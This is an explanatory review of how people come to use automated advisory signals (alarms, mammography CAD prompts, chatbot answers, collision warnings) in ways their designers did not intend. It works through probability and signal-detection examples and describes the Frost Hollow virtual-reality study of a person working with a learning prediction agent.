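# How people learn to use an automated advisor's signals in ways its designers did not intend

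## What advisory signals are for and how people come to use them otherwise

An advisory signal is an output of an automated system that informs a person who still decides or acts. Examples include alarms, prompts, risk scores, recommendations and chatbots' answers. A signal's intended use is the purpose its designers built it for, which the instructions, the training or the law usually state. People who work with a system for months learn when it gives a signal, when it doesn't and what errors it makes, and they start to use that knowledge for other purposes. An unintended use is one that people develop in this way and that the designers did not plan. It can help, harm or do both.

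### Three signals and their intended uses

In a neonatal intensive care unit, sensors on a premature baby measure heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen. When one of these leaves a preset range, the monitor sounds a tone and shows a red warning on its screen. A nurse is meant to notice the change and act immediately if the baby needs it. Bitan, Meyer and colleagues (2004) explain in *Nurses’ reactions to alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit* that manufacturers tend to set the limits cautiously, so that the alarm sounds even when an emergency is unlikely.

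In breast screening, computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and marks areas that may be abnormal. A specialist, called the reader, examines the image and these marks, called prompts, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) describes the design goal as helping readers notice features they might otherwise miss. Similarly, under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules in the Federal Register (2020), the software directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image and is not intended to replace the radiologist's review, sort cases by urgency or recommend a diagnosis. The FDA puts software for sorting and for diagnosis in separate classes. Under the reading procedure that Alberdi and colleagues studied, a reader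 could decide on a recall after seeing the prompts but was not to cancel one already decided on, even if the software had not marked the area.

A chatbot's answer has a much looser intended use, and the person who asked decides what to do with it. Makers commonly advise users to check important answers, but they do not tie the answer to one task, so it is harder to say which uses are unintended. Because a chatbot replies whenever someone asks, it also has no direct equivalent of an alarm's silence. The closest is an answer that leaves out a problem, such as a summary of a contract with no warning in it.

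### Basic terms

The hit rate is the share of real events that the system signals. A monitor that sounds for 95 of every 100 dangerous drops in oxygen has a hit rate of 95%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that the system signals. Software that marks 70 of every 100 healthy mammograms has a false-alarm rate of 70%. Medical papers usually report sensitivity, which is the hit rate, and specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

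A nurse cannot tell from either figure how likely it is that the alarm she has just heard is real. She needs the predictive value, which is the probability that an event is present given a signal, or absent given silence. It depends on how common the event is. Bitan and colleagues cite a 1986 survey of an intensive care unit in which only 8 of 1,455 alarms indicated a real danger, a predictive value of about half of one per cent. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate may give mostly false warnings. Silence is usually right because most moments on the road are safe, with or without a detector.

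Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which means acting as a signal suggests, from reliance, which means refraining from action or checks because there is no signal. His example is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. A pilot complies by acting on the warning and relies on the system by taking no precaution because there is no warning. Many other researchers use "reliance" more broadly, for any case in which a system's output shapes a decision, such as when a manager rewrites a letter after reading a chatbot's comments.

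Automation bias covers the errors people make by following a wrong output or by missing something the system failed to point out. A student who copies a wrong date from a chatbot makes an error of commission, and someone reading a scan who overlooks a cancer because the software did not mark it makes an error of omission. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use the term more narrowly in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, applying it only to wrong advice and treating missing advice under complacency.

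Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce what one must remember or compute. For example, a nurse may stop keeping track of when an infusion will finish because the pump will beep.

### The kinds of unintended use

The evidence concerns six kinds of use, which often occur together.

- Checking one's own judgement. A reader has already found a doubtful feature and looks to see whether the software marked it too. One reader told Alberdi and colleagues' observers that she would probably have let a case go without the prompt, but would now probably recall it. How much such agreement is worth depends on whether person and machine make correlated errors, that is, whether they tend to go wrong on the same cases.
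- Keeping time or remembering. People let a regular signal mark the moment for the next step, or stop holding something in mind because the system will bring it up.
- Reading silence as an all-clear. The absence of a prompt or an alarm becomes a reason to stop looking, or to settle a doubtful case as normal.
- Treating a backup as the main safeguard. Designers add an alarm behind a person's own watch, and the person gradually leaves the watching to the alarm. Bitan and colleagues note that nurses may stop collecting other information when an indicator is highly dependable.
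- Reordering work. A nurse hears an alarm, does not go to the baby at once, but moves that baby up the list of things to do next.
- Taking more risk. A driver with a collision warning follows the car ahead more closely than before. Risk compensation is the general name for taking more risk, or giving up other precautions, because a protective system is present.

People learn these uses by watching the system work. The readers in the mammography study built up what Alberdi and colleagues call a "biography" of the software, a set of beliefs about what it would and would not mark. They often said they had expected a particular prompt, and sometimes dismissed it because they had already judged the feature harmless. People can even learn to read a signal as the opposite of its official meaning. Bitan and colleagues suggest that a baby may set off the oxygen alarm by moving the arm the sensor is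 attached to. Frequent alarms could then indicate healthy activity, and a quiet monitor might be more worrying. They did not test this.

### Over-trust, disobedience and correct inference

A common explanation for such behaviour is that people trust the machine too much. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. Reliance is a behaviour that depends on trust but also on workload, the time available and people's confidence in their own skill. According to slides from the National Academies, neither trust nor reliance should be used as a measure of the other, because the correlation between them is often low. For example, the software affected the mammography readers' decisions even though some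 of them said they mistrusted it.

The most plausible explanation is that the mammogram readers had drawn a correct inference. Most mammograms carried prompts, and many prompts fell on harmless features, so readers learned that a prompt meant rather little and that an image without any was probably normal. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, call this "normative reliance", meaning reliance that fits a rational way of deciding.

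Relying on the absence of a prompt can still lead a reader to miss a cancer. She may search an unmarked image less thoroughly, or require stronger signs of cancer before she recalls the patient. Readers have a sensible reason to become stricter with unmarked images, since prompts lead to extra recalls and a screening programme can handle only so many. With prompts, such a reader may miss fewer cancers in total than she would alone, but still miss some that she would have caught alone.

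People also learn little from experience about rare failures. Few women in a screening programme have cancer, so a reader has few chances to see the software miss a cancer. If the software tends to fail on the same images that the reader finds difficult, the lack of a flag is least informative in the cases where she most wants reassurance. Inferring that an unflagged image is normal can be correct in most cases but wrong in these.

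People who use a signal in an unintended way may or may not be disobeying a rule. The reader who cancels a recall because no prompt appeared breaks the procedure, and Alberdi and colleagues' 2009 paper calls this "explicit diagnostic misuse". But a nurse who decides that an alarm can wait may be doing her job well. Bitan and colleagues argue that "always respond immediately" is the right rule only when the alarm is the only credible source of relevant information, the response takes priority over everything else, and the operator has no other scheduled task to perform with the system. None of these conditions holds for a nurse with several babies to look after. Pilots work under stricter rules and are told to treat every message from the collision-avoidance system as genuine and urgent.

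Sometimes the rule for using a signal is itself doubtful. In their 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues argue that readers may be psychologically unable to ignore missing prompts altogether. Requiring them to do so may also be "normatively incorrect", because it asks them to discard real information. The paper suggests a procedure that would lead readers to give a missing prompt about the right weight. That seems a better starting point than a ban, though someone has to work out what the right weight is.

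### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of this field's vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*, which divides people's dealings with automation into four kinds. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse means that people neglect or under-use automation, commonly because of false alarms. These often occur because designers ignored how rare the event was when they chose the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which can promote both misuse and disuse.

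The division usefully puts some of the blame on designers and managers. However, it mostly describes how much people rely on a system, and it does not easily account for people who rely on it for a purpose its designers did not intend. A nurse who uses alarms to decide which baby to see next is neither over-relying on them nor neglecting them. The division also does not distinguish people who were wrong to rely on the absence of an alarm from people who had good reason to rely on it but happened to miss a problem.

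"Complacency", a term often used alongside "misuse", has a similar weakness. Alberdi and colleagues' 2009 paper cites the psychologist Neville Moray's objection that the word implies a fault in the operator when the problem often lies in the tool. It also cites Wickens and Dixon's view that busy operators know the aid is imperfect but depend on it anyway to save their attention for other work. Parasuraman himself later stressed workload in a review with Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which places complacency in situations where several tasks compete for attention.

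### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what a well-informed person should conclude from a signal or its absence, but not whether anyone does. Alberdi and colleagues' 2009 paper, for instance, describes many ways an alerting tool might lead someone to miss an event, but only observation can show how much each one matters, which varies between systems, users and cases.

Experiments can show that a signal caused a change in behaviour, because the researcher controls who receives it. But participants may be answering a different question from the one the researcher has in mind, as the 2024 blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* points out. If a researcher does not say how common the event is or how serious a miss would be, participants make their own assumptions, and what looks like a bias may be a reasonable answer given those assumptions.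 Researchers also disagree on what good use of advice is. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) finds "appropriate reliance" defined variously as agreeing with an AI only when it is correct, reporting more trust when it is correct, and betting on the better of the human's and the machine's predictions. Results based on such different definitions cannot simply be combined. Clinical trials are also an imperfect guide to learned uses, because disease is often far more common in them than in ordinary practice, which changes how much people can infer from the absence of a signal, and because they may end before people have fully learned how the system behaves.

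Observing people at work is the best way to discover uses that nobody planned, but it provides weaker evidence about causes. Bitan and colleagues recorded alarms and treatments on one timeline, but they concede that they cannot say what caused any particular reaction. The sickest babies have more alarms and get more care, so alarms and care would be correlated to some extent even if nurses ignored the alarms. Logs of computer use have the same limitation on a larger scale, because they record what people did but not why.

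Incident reports can show in detail how a use contributed to harm, but they are little help in estimating how often it does, because nobody files a report when a shortcut works. Even harm may go unreported. The FDA noted in its 2020 order that it had received no device reports about these CAD products in ten years, although Alberdi and colleagues had by then found in experiments that missing prompts could make readers miss cancers. A reader who assumes an unmarked image is normal and misses a tumour has no broken device to report, and may never know that the software contributed.

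Interviews can provide reasons that logs and recordings don't, but only those that people know about and are willing to give. A reader can report that she cancelled a recall when no prompt appeared, but she may not notice if she slowly becomes stricter about borderline images over a year of using the software.

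## What a person can correctly infer from a signal and from its silence

A person who knows roughly how often a system is right can use elementary probability to work out what its output implies. Sometimes the answer supports a use that the instructions forbid. Invented cases are enough to show how this works.

### What silence is worth

Suppose an inspector checks welds with a scanner that beeps when it detects a possible crack. One weld in ten has a crack. The scanner beeps at 90% of cracked welds (its hit rate) and at 60% of sound ones (its false-alarm rate). It is meant to draw her attention to cracks she might overlook. Under her instructions, she may not skip the slower ultrasound test on a weld just because the scanner stayed silent.

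Out of 1,000 welds, 100 have cracks. A scanner beeps at 90 of the cracked welds and 540 of the 900 sound ones, so a beep raises the probability of a crack from 10% to 14.3% (90 of 630). The scanner stays silent at the other 370 welds, 10 of which have cracks, so silence lowers the probability to 2.7%.

A beep multiplies the odds of a crack by 1.5 (the 90% hit rate divided by the 60% false-alarm rate), and silence divides them by 4 (40% divided by 10%). As long as the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, silence shifts the odds more than a signal does whenever the false-alarm rate is the closer of the two to 50%. Designers who accept many false alarms to miss very little tend to build systems of this kind, such as the CAD software used in breast screening.

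Whether the inspector should act on the silence depends on what her mistakes cost. Suppose that an ultrasound test costs one unit and finds every crack, and that a missed crack costs 20 units. A test is then worth doing when the probability of a crack is above 5%. She should test every weld if she has no scanner, and she should also test after a beep, so only silence changes her decision. Skipping the 370 silent welds saves 370 units in tests and costs 200 units in ten missed cracks, so she should skip them. If a missed crack cost 50 units, those ten would cost 500 units and she should go back to testing everything. The instruction may therefore be a good one, even though silence is informative, because misses are very expensive.

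Now suppose that some welds sit at awkward angles, where the scanner beeps at only 30% of cracked welds but still beeps at 60% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 awkward welds, 430 produce no beep, and 70 of those have cracks. A weld that produces no beep now has a 16.3% chance of being cracked, up from 10% before the scan. A hit rate below the false-alarm rate is an extreme case, but even if the two rates were equal, silence would leave the probability at 10% and she would be wrong to skip the test.

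She may never notice this, because she sees easy and awkward welds mixed together. If one weld in ten is awkward, the scanner is silent at 376 of every 1,000 welds and misses 16 cracks. On average, a weld has only a 4.3% chance of a crack when the scanner is silent, so her habit is still worthwhile. But 7 of the 16 missed cracks are in the 43 awkward welds where the scanner is silent. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in breast screening, where software helped weaker readers with easy cancers and hindered the best readers on difficult ones.

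### What agreement is worth

People also use advice to check a conclusion they have already reached. Suppose a paralegal decides whether a contract clause allows early termination, then asks a chatbot the same yes/no question. Each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so they agree in 68%. When they agree, they are right 94.1% of the time (64/68).

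If both are wrong together in 12% of cases, each is wrong alone in 8%, and both are right in 72%. When they agree, they are then right 85.7% of the time (72 divided by 84). If they always make the same errors, agreement adds nothing to the 80% she started with.

| Both wrong | Answers agree | Agreed answers that are correct | Paralegal's errors that show up as disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 94.1% | 80% |
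| 12% | 84% | 85.7% | 40% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The more often a chatbot's answers match a paralegal's, the weaker the evidence each match gives her that she is right. If she judged chatbots by how often they confirmed her view, she would prefer the one that was useless as a check. When the answers differ, each is equally likely to be right, so switching to the chatbot's answer doesn't help her. The disagreement is useful only if it leads her to check further, such as by rereading the clause or asking a lawyer. With more than two possible answers, agreement would usually be stronger evidence, because two wrong answers could differ.

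A person and a machine can make the same errors even if neither influences the other. Suppose a third of the clauses are ambiguous, and the paralegal and the chatbot each get 60% of these wrong but make no mistakes on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time. If they work independently, both get 36% of the ambiguous clauses wrong, which is 12% of all clauses. When they agree, they are right 85.7% of the time across all clauses, as in the middle row of the table, but only 31% of the time on the ambiguous clauses, where she most wants a second opinion.

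Seeing the advice first can have the same overall effect. Suppose the paralegal's errors are again independent of the chatbot's when she thinks for herself, but she now reads its answer first and copies it in half of all cases. The two agree in 84% of cases instead of 68%, because they always agree when she copies. Both are wrong in 12% of cases, so when they agree, they are again right 85.7% of the time. Her accuracy is still 80%, so she can't tell from her results that the check has become weaker. She may even feel more confident, because the chatbot seems to confirm her answers more often.

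*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) discusses the order in which readers of mammograms look at the X-ray and the computer's prompts. A reader who examines the X-ray first is better able to reach an unbiased conclusion, but looking at both together seems faster and less work. Even readers told to judge the X-ray first may slip into looking at both together, perhaps unconsciously, because the set-up does not necessarily stop them.

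### A cue that comes too late to act on

A signal that comes too late to serve as a warning can still help a person predict the next event. For example, a worker might stand beside a pipe that vents steam at regular intervals, with a warning light that comes on just as the steam starts. The light comes too late for her to step back, but she can count the seconds from it to predict the next venting. The Frost Hollow study, in which one person worked with a learning machine, includes a real case of a late cue.

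Suppose the worker can also estimate the time until the next venting from the sound of the pipe, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 2 seconds, compared with 1 second when she counts from the light. If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared). The weights are 1/4 for the sound and 1 for the count, or 20% and 80% of the total. If she estimates 25 seconds from the sound and 30 from the count, her best estimate is 29 seconds, with a standard deviation of √(1 / (1/4 + 1)), or about 0.89 seconds.

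This is a large improvement on the sound alone but a small one on the count alone, and she can easily lose it. If she gives both estimates equal weight, the standard deviation is 1.12 seconds, which is worse than using the count alone. Correlated errors also reduce the benefit. If she uses the same sense of rhythm for both estimates and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the sound is zero.

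### Moving the threshold

The inspector's calculation assumed that she had no evidence of her own about a weld. A person usually has some, and signal detection theory describes how to combine it with a signal. The theory treats the person's evidence as a single quantity, such as how suspicious a shadow on an X-ray looks. Events produce higher values on average than non-events, but the two ranges overlap. The person chooses a threshold and responds when the evidence exceeds it. A lower threshold catches more events but causes more false alarms. The person's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

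The best threshold for concluding that the event is happening depends on how common the event is and how serious each kind of error is. Because the event is more likely after a signal than after silence, the person should need less evidence after a signal and more after silence. Meyer calls lowering the threshold after a signal "compliance" and raising it after silence "reliance".

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives an example in which the person and the aid are equally sensitive (d′ = 1) and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The aid's settings imply a hit rate of 79% and a false-alarm rate of 42%. On a scale where zero lies midway between the two averages, the person's best threshold is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 after silence. Silence should therefore move the person's threshold further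 (by 1.00) than an alert does (by 0.63).

Working alone, such an ideal user detects 88% of events and raises a false alarm on 58% of non-events. With the aid, she detects 97% of the events it signals but only 57% of those it misses. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* averages these two rates, weighted by how often the aid detects or misses an event, and finds that her overall hit rate is still 88%. Her false-alarm rate falls to 45%. She is better off with the aid, even though she misses 43% of unsignalled events, compared with 12% of events when she works alone. More misses on unsignalled events are therefore weak evidence of carelessness unless researchers also count what users gained elsewhere.

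The possible gains are modest. By Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, a person and an aid that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the aid's d′ is only 0.5, the person improves from 1 to 1.08 at best. If the aid's d′ is 2, they reach 2.06 together, so the person adds almost nothing. The gain would be larger if the aid showed how strong its evidence was, instead of only sounding or staying silent. Under the same assumptions, someone who relies too much on a poor aid can do worse than she would alone, and someone who relies too little on an excellent aid can do worse than the aid alone.

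The designer also chooses the alarm's threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before it sounds. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person and an alarm that observe partly correlated information. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm the best hit and false-alarm rates by itself. In the model, this threshold is not the best one for the person and alarm together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the person monitors the process and how much other work she has. A threshold may therefore stop working well after people change how they use the alarm.

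Meyer and Kuchar cite a long line of research showing that people move their thresholds less than they should. In Meyer's experiment *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students partly adjusted to how informative a warning was but never stopped responding to warnings that carried no information. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, found that a mixture of two strategies fitted their data best, with people moving their threshold too little on some trials and adopting the aid's answer on others. The theory is therefore more useful for working out which way experience should move people's thresholds than for predicting how far they will move.

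### Person and machine as one system

Meyer and Kuchar assume that, given the true state of the world, the person's information and the aid's are unrelated. Strigini and colleagues built a model in which some cases are hard for both. They borrowed the idea of diversity from reliability engineering, which means combining different components in the hope that one will work when another fails.

The simplest version of the model treats the reader and the software as two independent searchers. A cancer escapes detection only if both miss it, and the probability of this is:

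P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two tend to have trouble with the same cases, negative if each tends to be strong where the other is weak, and zero if the difficulty of a case for one is unrelated to its difficulty for the other. In the paralegal example, the product of the two error rates was 4% and the covariance was 8%, for a total of 12%.

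Strigini and colleagues doubted that this version fits real reading, because it assumes that the software has no effect on how the reader searches or on how she judges what she finds. They replaced it with a model that allows any such effect. For each class of cases, it uses the reader's probability of missing a cancer when the software is right, and her probability of missing it when the software fails. Their illustration uses made-up but realistic values:

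| Cancers | Share in practice | Software fails | Reader misses when software is right | Reader misses when software fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. If the designers cut the software's failures on easy cancers to a tenth, the figure falls only to 18.7%. If they do the same for difficult cancers, which are only a tenth of the total, it falls to 17.1%. The effect depends on the gap between the last two columns, which is 4 percentage points for easy cancers and 50 for difficult ones. Improving the software helps most with cancers on which it often fails and the reader does much worse when it fails.

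A large gap can arise even if the software's failures do not cause the reader's. A class labelled "difficult" may contain some cancers that both usually find and others that both usually miss. The reader would then do worse on the cancers the software missed, even if she ignored it. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare readers' results on the same cases with and without the software.

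In the model, a learned use could also cancel an improvement. Suppose readers came to trust silence on easy cancers, so that they missed 50% of those the software failed to mark, instead of 18%. The overall miss rate would rise from 18.9% to 20.9%. This increase is slightly larger than the reduction the designers could achieve by cutting failures on difficult cancers to a tenth. In exchange, readers might save time or recall fewer healthy women, and the comparison would have to include these benefits.

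### Spending the safety gain

The ideal user in Meyer and Kuchar's example found no more events with the aid than without it, and took the whole benefit as fewer false alarms. Screening readers who become stricter about unmarked images make a similar trade, as do drivers who go faster because a collision warning protects them. According to the theory of risk compensation, this is a choice. People accept some danger in return for speed, comfort or less effort, and a protective system makes going faster less dangerous.

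In a simple model, a sensible driver gives up most of a warning system's protection in order to drive faster. Suppose she chooses the speed v that minimizes a/v + bv⁴, where a/v is the burden of travel time and bv⁴ is the expected harm from crashes, assumed to rise with the fourth power of speed. Her best speed is then proportional to b^(−1/5). If the warning system halves b, and so halves the danger at any given speed, a driver who used to choose 100 km/h should now choose about 115. Her expected harm from crashes falls by 13%, rather than the 50% it would have fallen if she had stayed at 100 km/h.

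At 119 km/h her extra speed would cancel the system's entire safety benefit, and above that she would be less safe than before she had it. The margin between a sensible adjustment and a harmful one is only about 4 km/h, so small mistakes about the system matter. If she believes it removes three quarters of the danger when it removes only half, she will choose 132 km/h, and her expected crash cost will be 52% higher than without the system.

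How much protection the driver keeps depends on how steeply danger rises with speed. If the expected crash cost were proportional to speed, the same driver would go 41% faster and keep a 29% reduction in that cost. If the cost rose more steeply than the fourth power of speed, she would keep a reduction of less than 13%. A stronger version of the theory, risk homeostasis, holds that people aim for a fixed level of risk and so offset the entire safety gain. The model does not support that as a general rule, because a driver who weighs costs as the model assumes always keeps part of the benefit if she judges the system correctly.

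Even a sensible exchange can move risk from one situation or person to another. If the system cannot detect cyclists at night, it gives them no protection then, but they still meet a driver going 115 km/h instead of 100, which raises the danger to them by 74% on the same fourth-power assumption. Alberdi and colleagues' 2009 paper raises the same concern about medical aids, which might reduce risk for the average patient while increasing it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. The driver's calculation also leaves out harm to other people unless she chooses to count it, so an exchange that is rational for her may be bad for road users as a whole.

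### When a learned use stops working

A learned use depends on facts about the system and its surroundings, and these can change without the user knowing. The most direct change is in the system's reliability. Suppose the makers of the inspector's scanner respond to complaints about false alarms with an update that cuts the false-alarm rate from 60% to 10% and the hit rate from 90% to 60%. The probability of a crack is now 40% after a beep, up from 14.3%, and 4.7% after silence, up from 2.7%. An inspector who has learned to ignore beeps and trust silence is now wrong to ignore them, and she takes almost twice the risk when she skips a test after silence. If the scanner fails altogether, the probability of a crack after silence is 10%, but the silence sounds the same to her. Similarly, if the interval changes by 3 seconds for the worker who times the steam, her combined estimate is off by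 2.4 seconds until she notices.

The event may also become more or less common. If a bad batch of steel raises the share of cracked welds from 10% to 30%, silence from the original scanner means a 9.7% chance of a crack, about as high as the risk that used to justify testing every weld. The scanner's hit and false-alarm rates have not changed, so a technician who tested it would find no fault. With the same error rates, silence would mean an 11% chance of disease in a clinical trial where a third of the cases had it, but only 0.25% in ordinary practice where 1% did. People who have learned to trust silence in ordinary practice could be right to do so there but wrong to do so in the trial.

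People find it harder to correct for varying difficulty through experience. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, question the common assumption that users stop making errors of this kind once they know a tool's strengths and weaknesses. Experience shows users that the tool can fail, but also that it is normally reliable. They learn most easily to recognise its failures in situations they judge well themselves, where they need the tool least. An inspector will notice when the scanner misses an obvious crack, but not when it misses one that she can't see either.

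She could still learn from such cases if somebody told her afterwards what each weld contained. But when she skips a test because the scanner was silent, she usually doesn't find out whether it was right. Silence may then seem perfectly reliable to her however many cracks she has passed, which gives her a reason to skip more tests. Even with complete feedback, people learn slowly when events are rare. If 1% of cases contain an event, one case in ten is difficult, and the system misses 70% of the events in difficult cases, a person will meet such a miss only about once in every 1,400 cases.

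## One person and a learning machine: the Frost Hollow study

A small virtual-reality study, *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues, 2021), contains an unusually detailed first-hand account of a person finding new uses for a warning. The participant worked with a co-agent, a machine that shares a task with a person and communicates with them while both act. The co-agent began every trial with no knowledge and learned during it, so its warnings could go from useless to useful within a few minutes.

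The researchers, at DeepMind and the University of Alberta, had planned to recruit outside volunteers, but COVID-19 restrictions prevented this, so a member of the team took part instead. The researchers describe the work as a pilot.

### The task

The participant wore a headset and stood in a snowy clearing called the Frost Hollow. He gathered heat in a warm spot, 33 cm across, at its centre. His heat gauge took about 27 seconds to fill, and he could then raise a controller above his head to bank one point. About every 20 seconds a cold wind blew for four seconds. If he was within a metre of the centre at the time, he lost all his heat in a fifth of a second, though he kept his banked points.

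The calm between winds never lasted more than 22 seconds, so he could not fill the gauge in one go. He had to step out before each wind to keep his heat, then come back. He lost it all if he left too late, but leaving early wasted time. To make counting harder, the researchers hid the gauge until it was nine-tenths full and played bird calls and wind noises at irregular moments.

The wind followed one of three schedules. On the fixed schedule, the calm periods in a trial were all the same length. On the drifting schedule, each calm period differed from the one before by up to two seconds. On the random schedule, each lasted anywhere from 12 to 22 seconds. The controller in his left hand vibrated while the wind blew, and the one in his right hand vibrated when the co-agent predicted wind. The right-hand vibration was meant as a cue to leave.

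### How the co-agent learned to warn

The co-agent's prediction was a general value function, which comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning based on trial and error. An ordinary value function predicts future reward. A general value function predicts the future total of any signal the designer chooses, in this case the wind:

v(s) = E[ C(t+1) + γ·C(t+2) + γ²·C(t+3) + … | the state at time t is s ]

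Here C is 1 when the wind is blowing and 0 otherwise, and E means the average over what might follow state s. The discount γ was 0.99, so wind one step later counted 1% less. Each step lasted about 8 milliseconds. The value is therefore close to zero just after the wind stops and climbs towards 100 as the next wind approaches.

The co-agent had to estimate this value from experience. At each step it calculated an error:

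error = C(t+1) + γ × (new prediction) − (old prediction)

When the error was positive, the prediction had been too low, so the co-agent raised it. It also adjusted its predictions for the moments before that step, so after only a few encounters with the wind, its prediction rose before the next one.

The right-hand controller vibrated whenever the prediction was above 10. In *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making*, Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues (2022) call this Pavlovian signalling. The machine learns the prediction, but a fixed rule turns it into a signal. The name refers to Pavlov's dogs, which learned to expect food and then salivated by reflex. With the settings used here, a perfect prediction would pass 10 about 1.8 seconds before the wind. The participant needed 0.89 seconds to get clear, not counting his reaction time.

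The co-agent tracked the time since the last wind had ended, and the study compared two ways of representing it. The "bit cascade" divided it into 40 slices of half a second each. The "tile-coded trace" also had 40 slices, but they grew longer as time passed. According to its published settings, the first slice lasted about a tenth of a second, while the last began nearly 15 seconds after the wind ended and covered everything from then on.

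Long slices are imprecise but quick to learn. If the wind returns after 16 seconds, the last slice of the trace covers both the wind and the second or so before it, so what the co-agent learns during the wind immediately raises its prediction for the moment before. With the bit cascade, the co-agent has to learn a separate value for each half-second, and it has no learned values for the later slices if the wind comes later than ever before.

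### Ten sessions with one participant

The participant completed ten sessions over a month. Each session had nine five-minute trials, which paired each of the three schedules once with the bit cascade, once with the trace and once with no co-agent. He did not know the order of the trials. Other team members analysed the results and his written notes separately, then compared them.

He did not score significantly more points with either co-agent on any schedule. However, points were a coarse measure. Even with perfect timing, he had time to gather enough heat for only about nine points per trial, and he did each combination only ten times.

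On the fixed schedule, the wind hit him less often when he had a co-agent (p = 0.04 for the bit cascade and 0.02 for the trace, corrected for multiple comparisons). On the random schedule only the trace reduced his exposure, and on the drifting schedule neither did. He gathered less heat with the trace than with the bit cascade on both the drifting and random schedules. He seems to have been more cautious with the trace and to have given up about as much heat as he saved.

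The comparison with no co-agent has a weakness. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022), a longer report on the same study, gives the full order of trials. The three trials without a co-agent always came one after another, at the start of one session and the end of the next, because the participant would have recognised them anyway. He was therefore more likely to be unpractised or tired in those trials, which could account for some of the extra hits.

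The difference between the two co-agents is clearer. On the fixed schedule, the trace gave reliably useful warnings after only the second wind of a trial, while the bit cascade took until about the sixth or seventh of roughly 15 winds. The participant's movements matched this. With the trace, he nearly always waited for the vibration before leaving, sometimes starting with the second or third wind. With the bit cascade on the fixed schedule, he generally relied on his own count and left before the vibration.

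He could also stop relying on the signal. In one random-schedule trial that Pilarski and colleagues describe, the bit cascade first gave a useful warning at the fourth wind, then failed to give a reliable one at five of the next six, and the wind hit him several times. By the eleventh wind he had gone back to his own count and was leaving well before the vibration, so he lost heating time.

The bit cascade eventually made more accurate predictions than the trace because its slices were finer near the wind. Brenneis and colleagues suggest that learning quickly may matter more for trust than eventual accuracy. But they did not measure trust directly, and a preference for warnings that arrive in time would also explain the behaviour.

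### What else he used the vibration for

After each session, the participant wrote about how he had counted, when he had gained or lost confidence in the co-agent, and what he had used it for. Several of these uses were not in the original design.

His best-known use of the vibration was to check his own count. Sometimes, particularly when the wind returned quickly, the vibration came too late for him to escape. In those cases he left by his own count, then compared the timing of the vibration with what he expected. He wrote that he "mainly used it as a checksum", a computing term for a small value that reveals whether data contain an error.

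The check might have worked because the participant and the co-agent both timed from the end of the last wind but were likely to make different errors. He suspected that his counting changed speed in the excitement of banking a point, which would not affect the software's clock. The check was less useful on the random schedule, where he could not have predicted the wind even with a perfect count.

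He also used the vibration to work out which schedule he was on, and called the co-agent "off-board memory" and a "sanity check". When the gap between the vibration and the wind grew or shrank, he took this as evidence that the schedule was changing and adjusted his counting. In later sessions he stopped trying to identify the schedule and went by his sense of how the vibration related to the wind.

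On the fixed schedule, the wind hit the participant less often with the bit cascade than with no co-agent, although he usually left before its vibration. Pilarski and colleagues use the checksum to explain this, since checking his count against the vibration may have improved the count. But the bit cascade also gave timely warnings later in a trial, which could have helped him avoid the wind the few times he was slow to leave. His notes don't show which explanation is right, because he wrote them after whole sessions and did not link his remarks to a particular co-agent.

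He also relied on the co-agent so that he could let his attention wander. Counting tired him, and with a co-agent he could relax and expect a vibration if he needed to concentrate again. On some trials he gradually stopped counting without meaning to, realised "in a bit of a panic" that he had lost track, and then felt the vibration and got out in time. He thought he handed over the timing too eagerly and too early. Unlike the checksum, this habit removes the independent count he would need if the co-agent failed.

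The third use was to take more risk. If the gauge was almost full when the vibration came, he sometimes stayed to finish filling it, which he called "racing the pulse". He wrote that a trained co-agent gave him a "lower bound of safety" from which he could choose how much to risk, much as a driver might with a collision warning.

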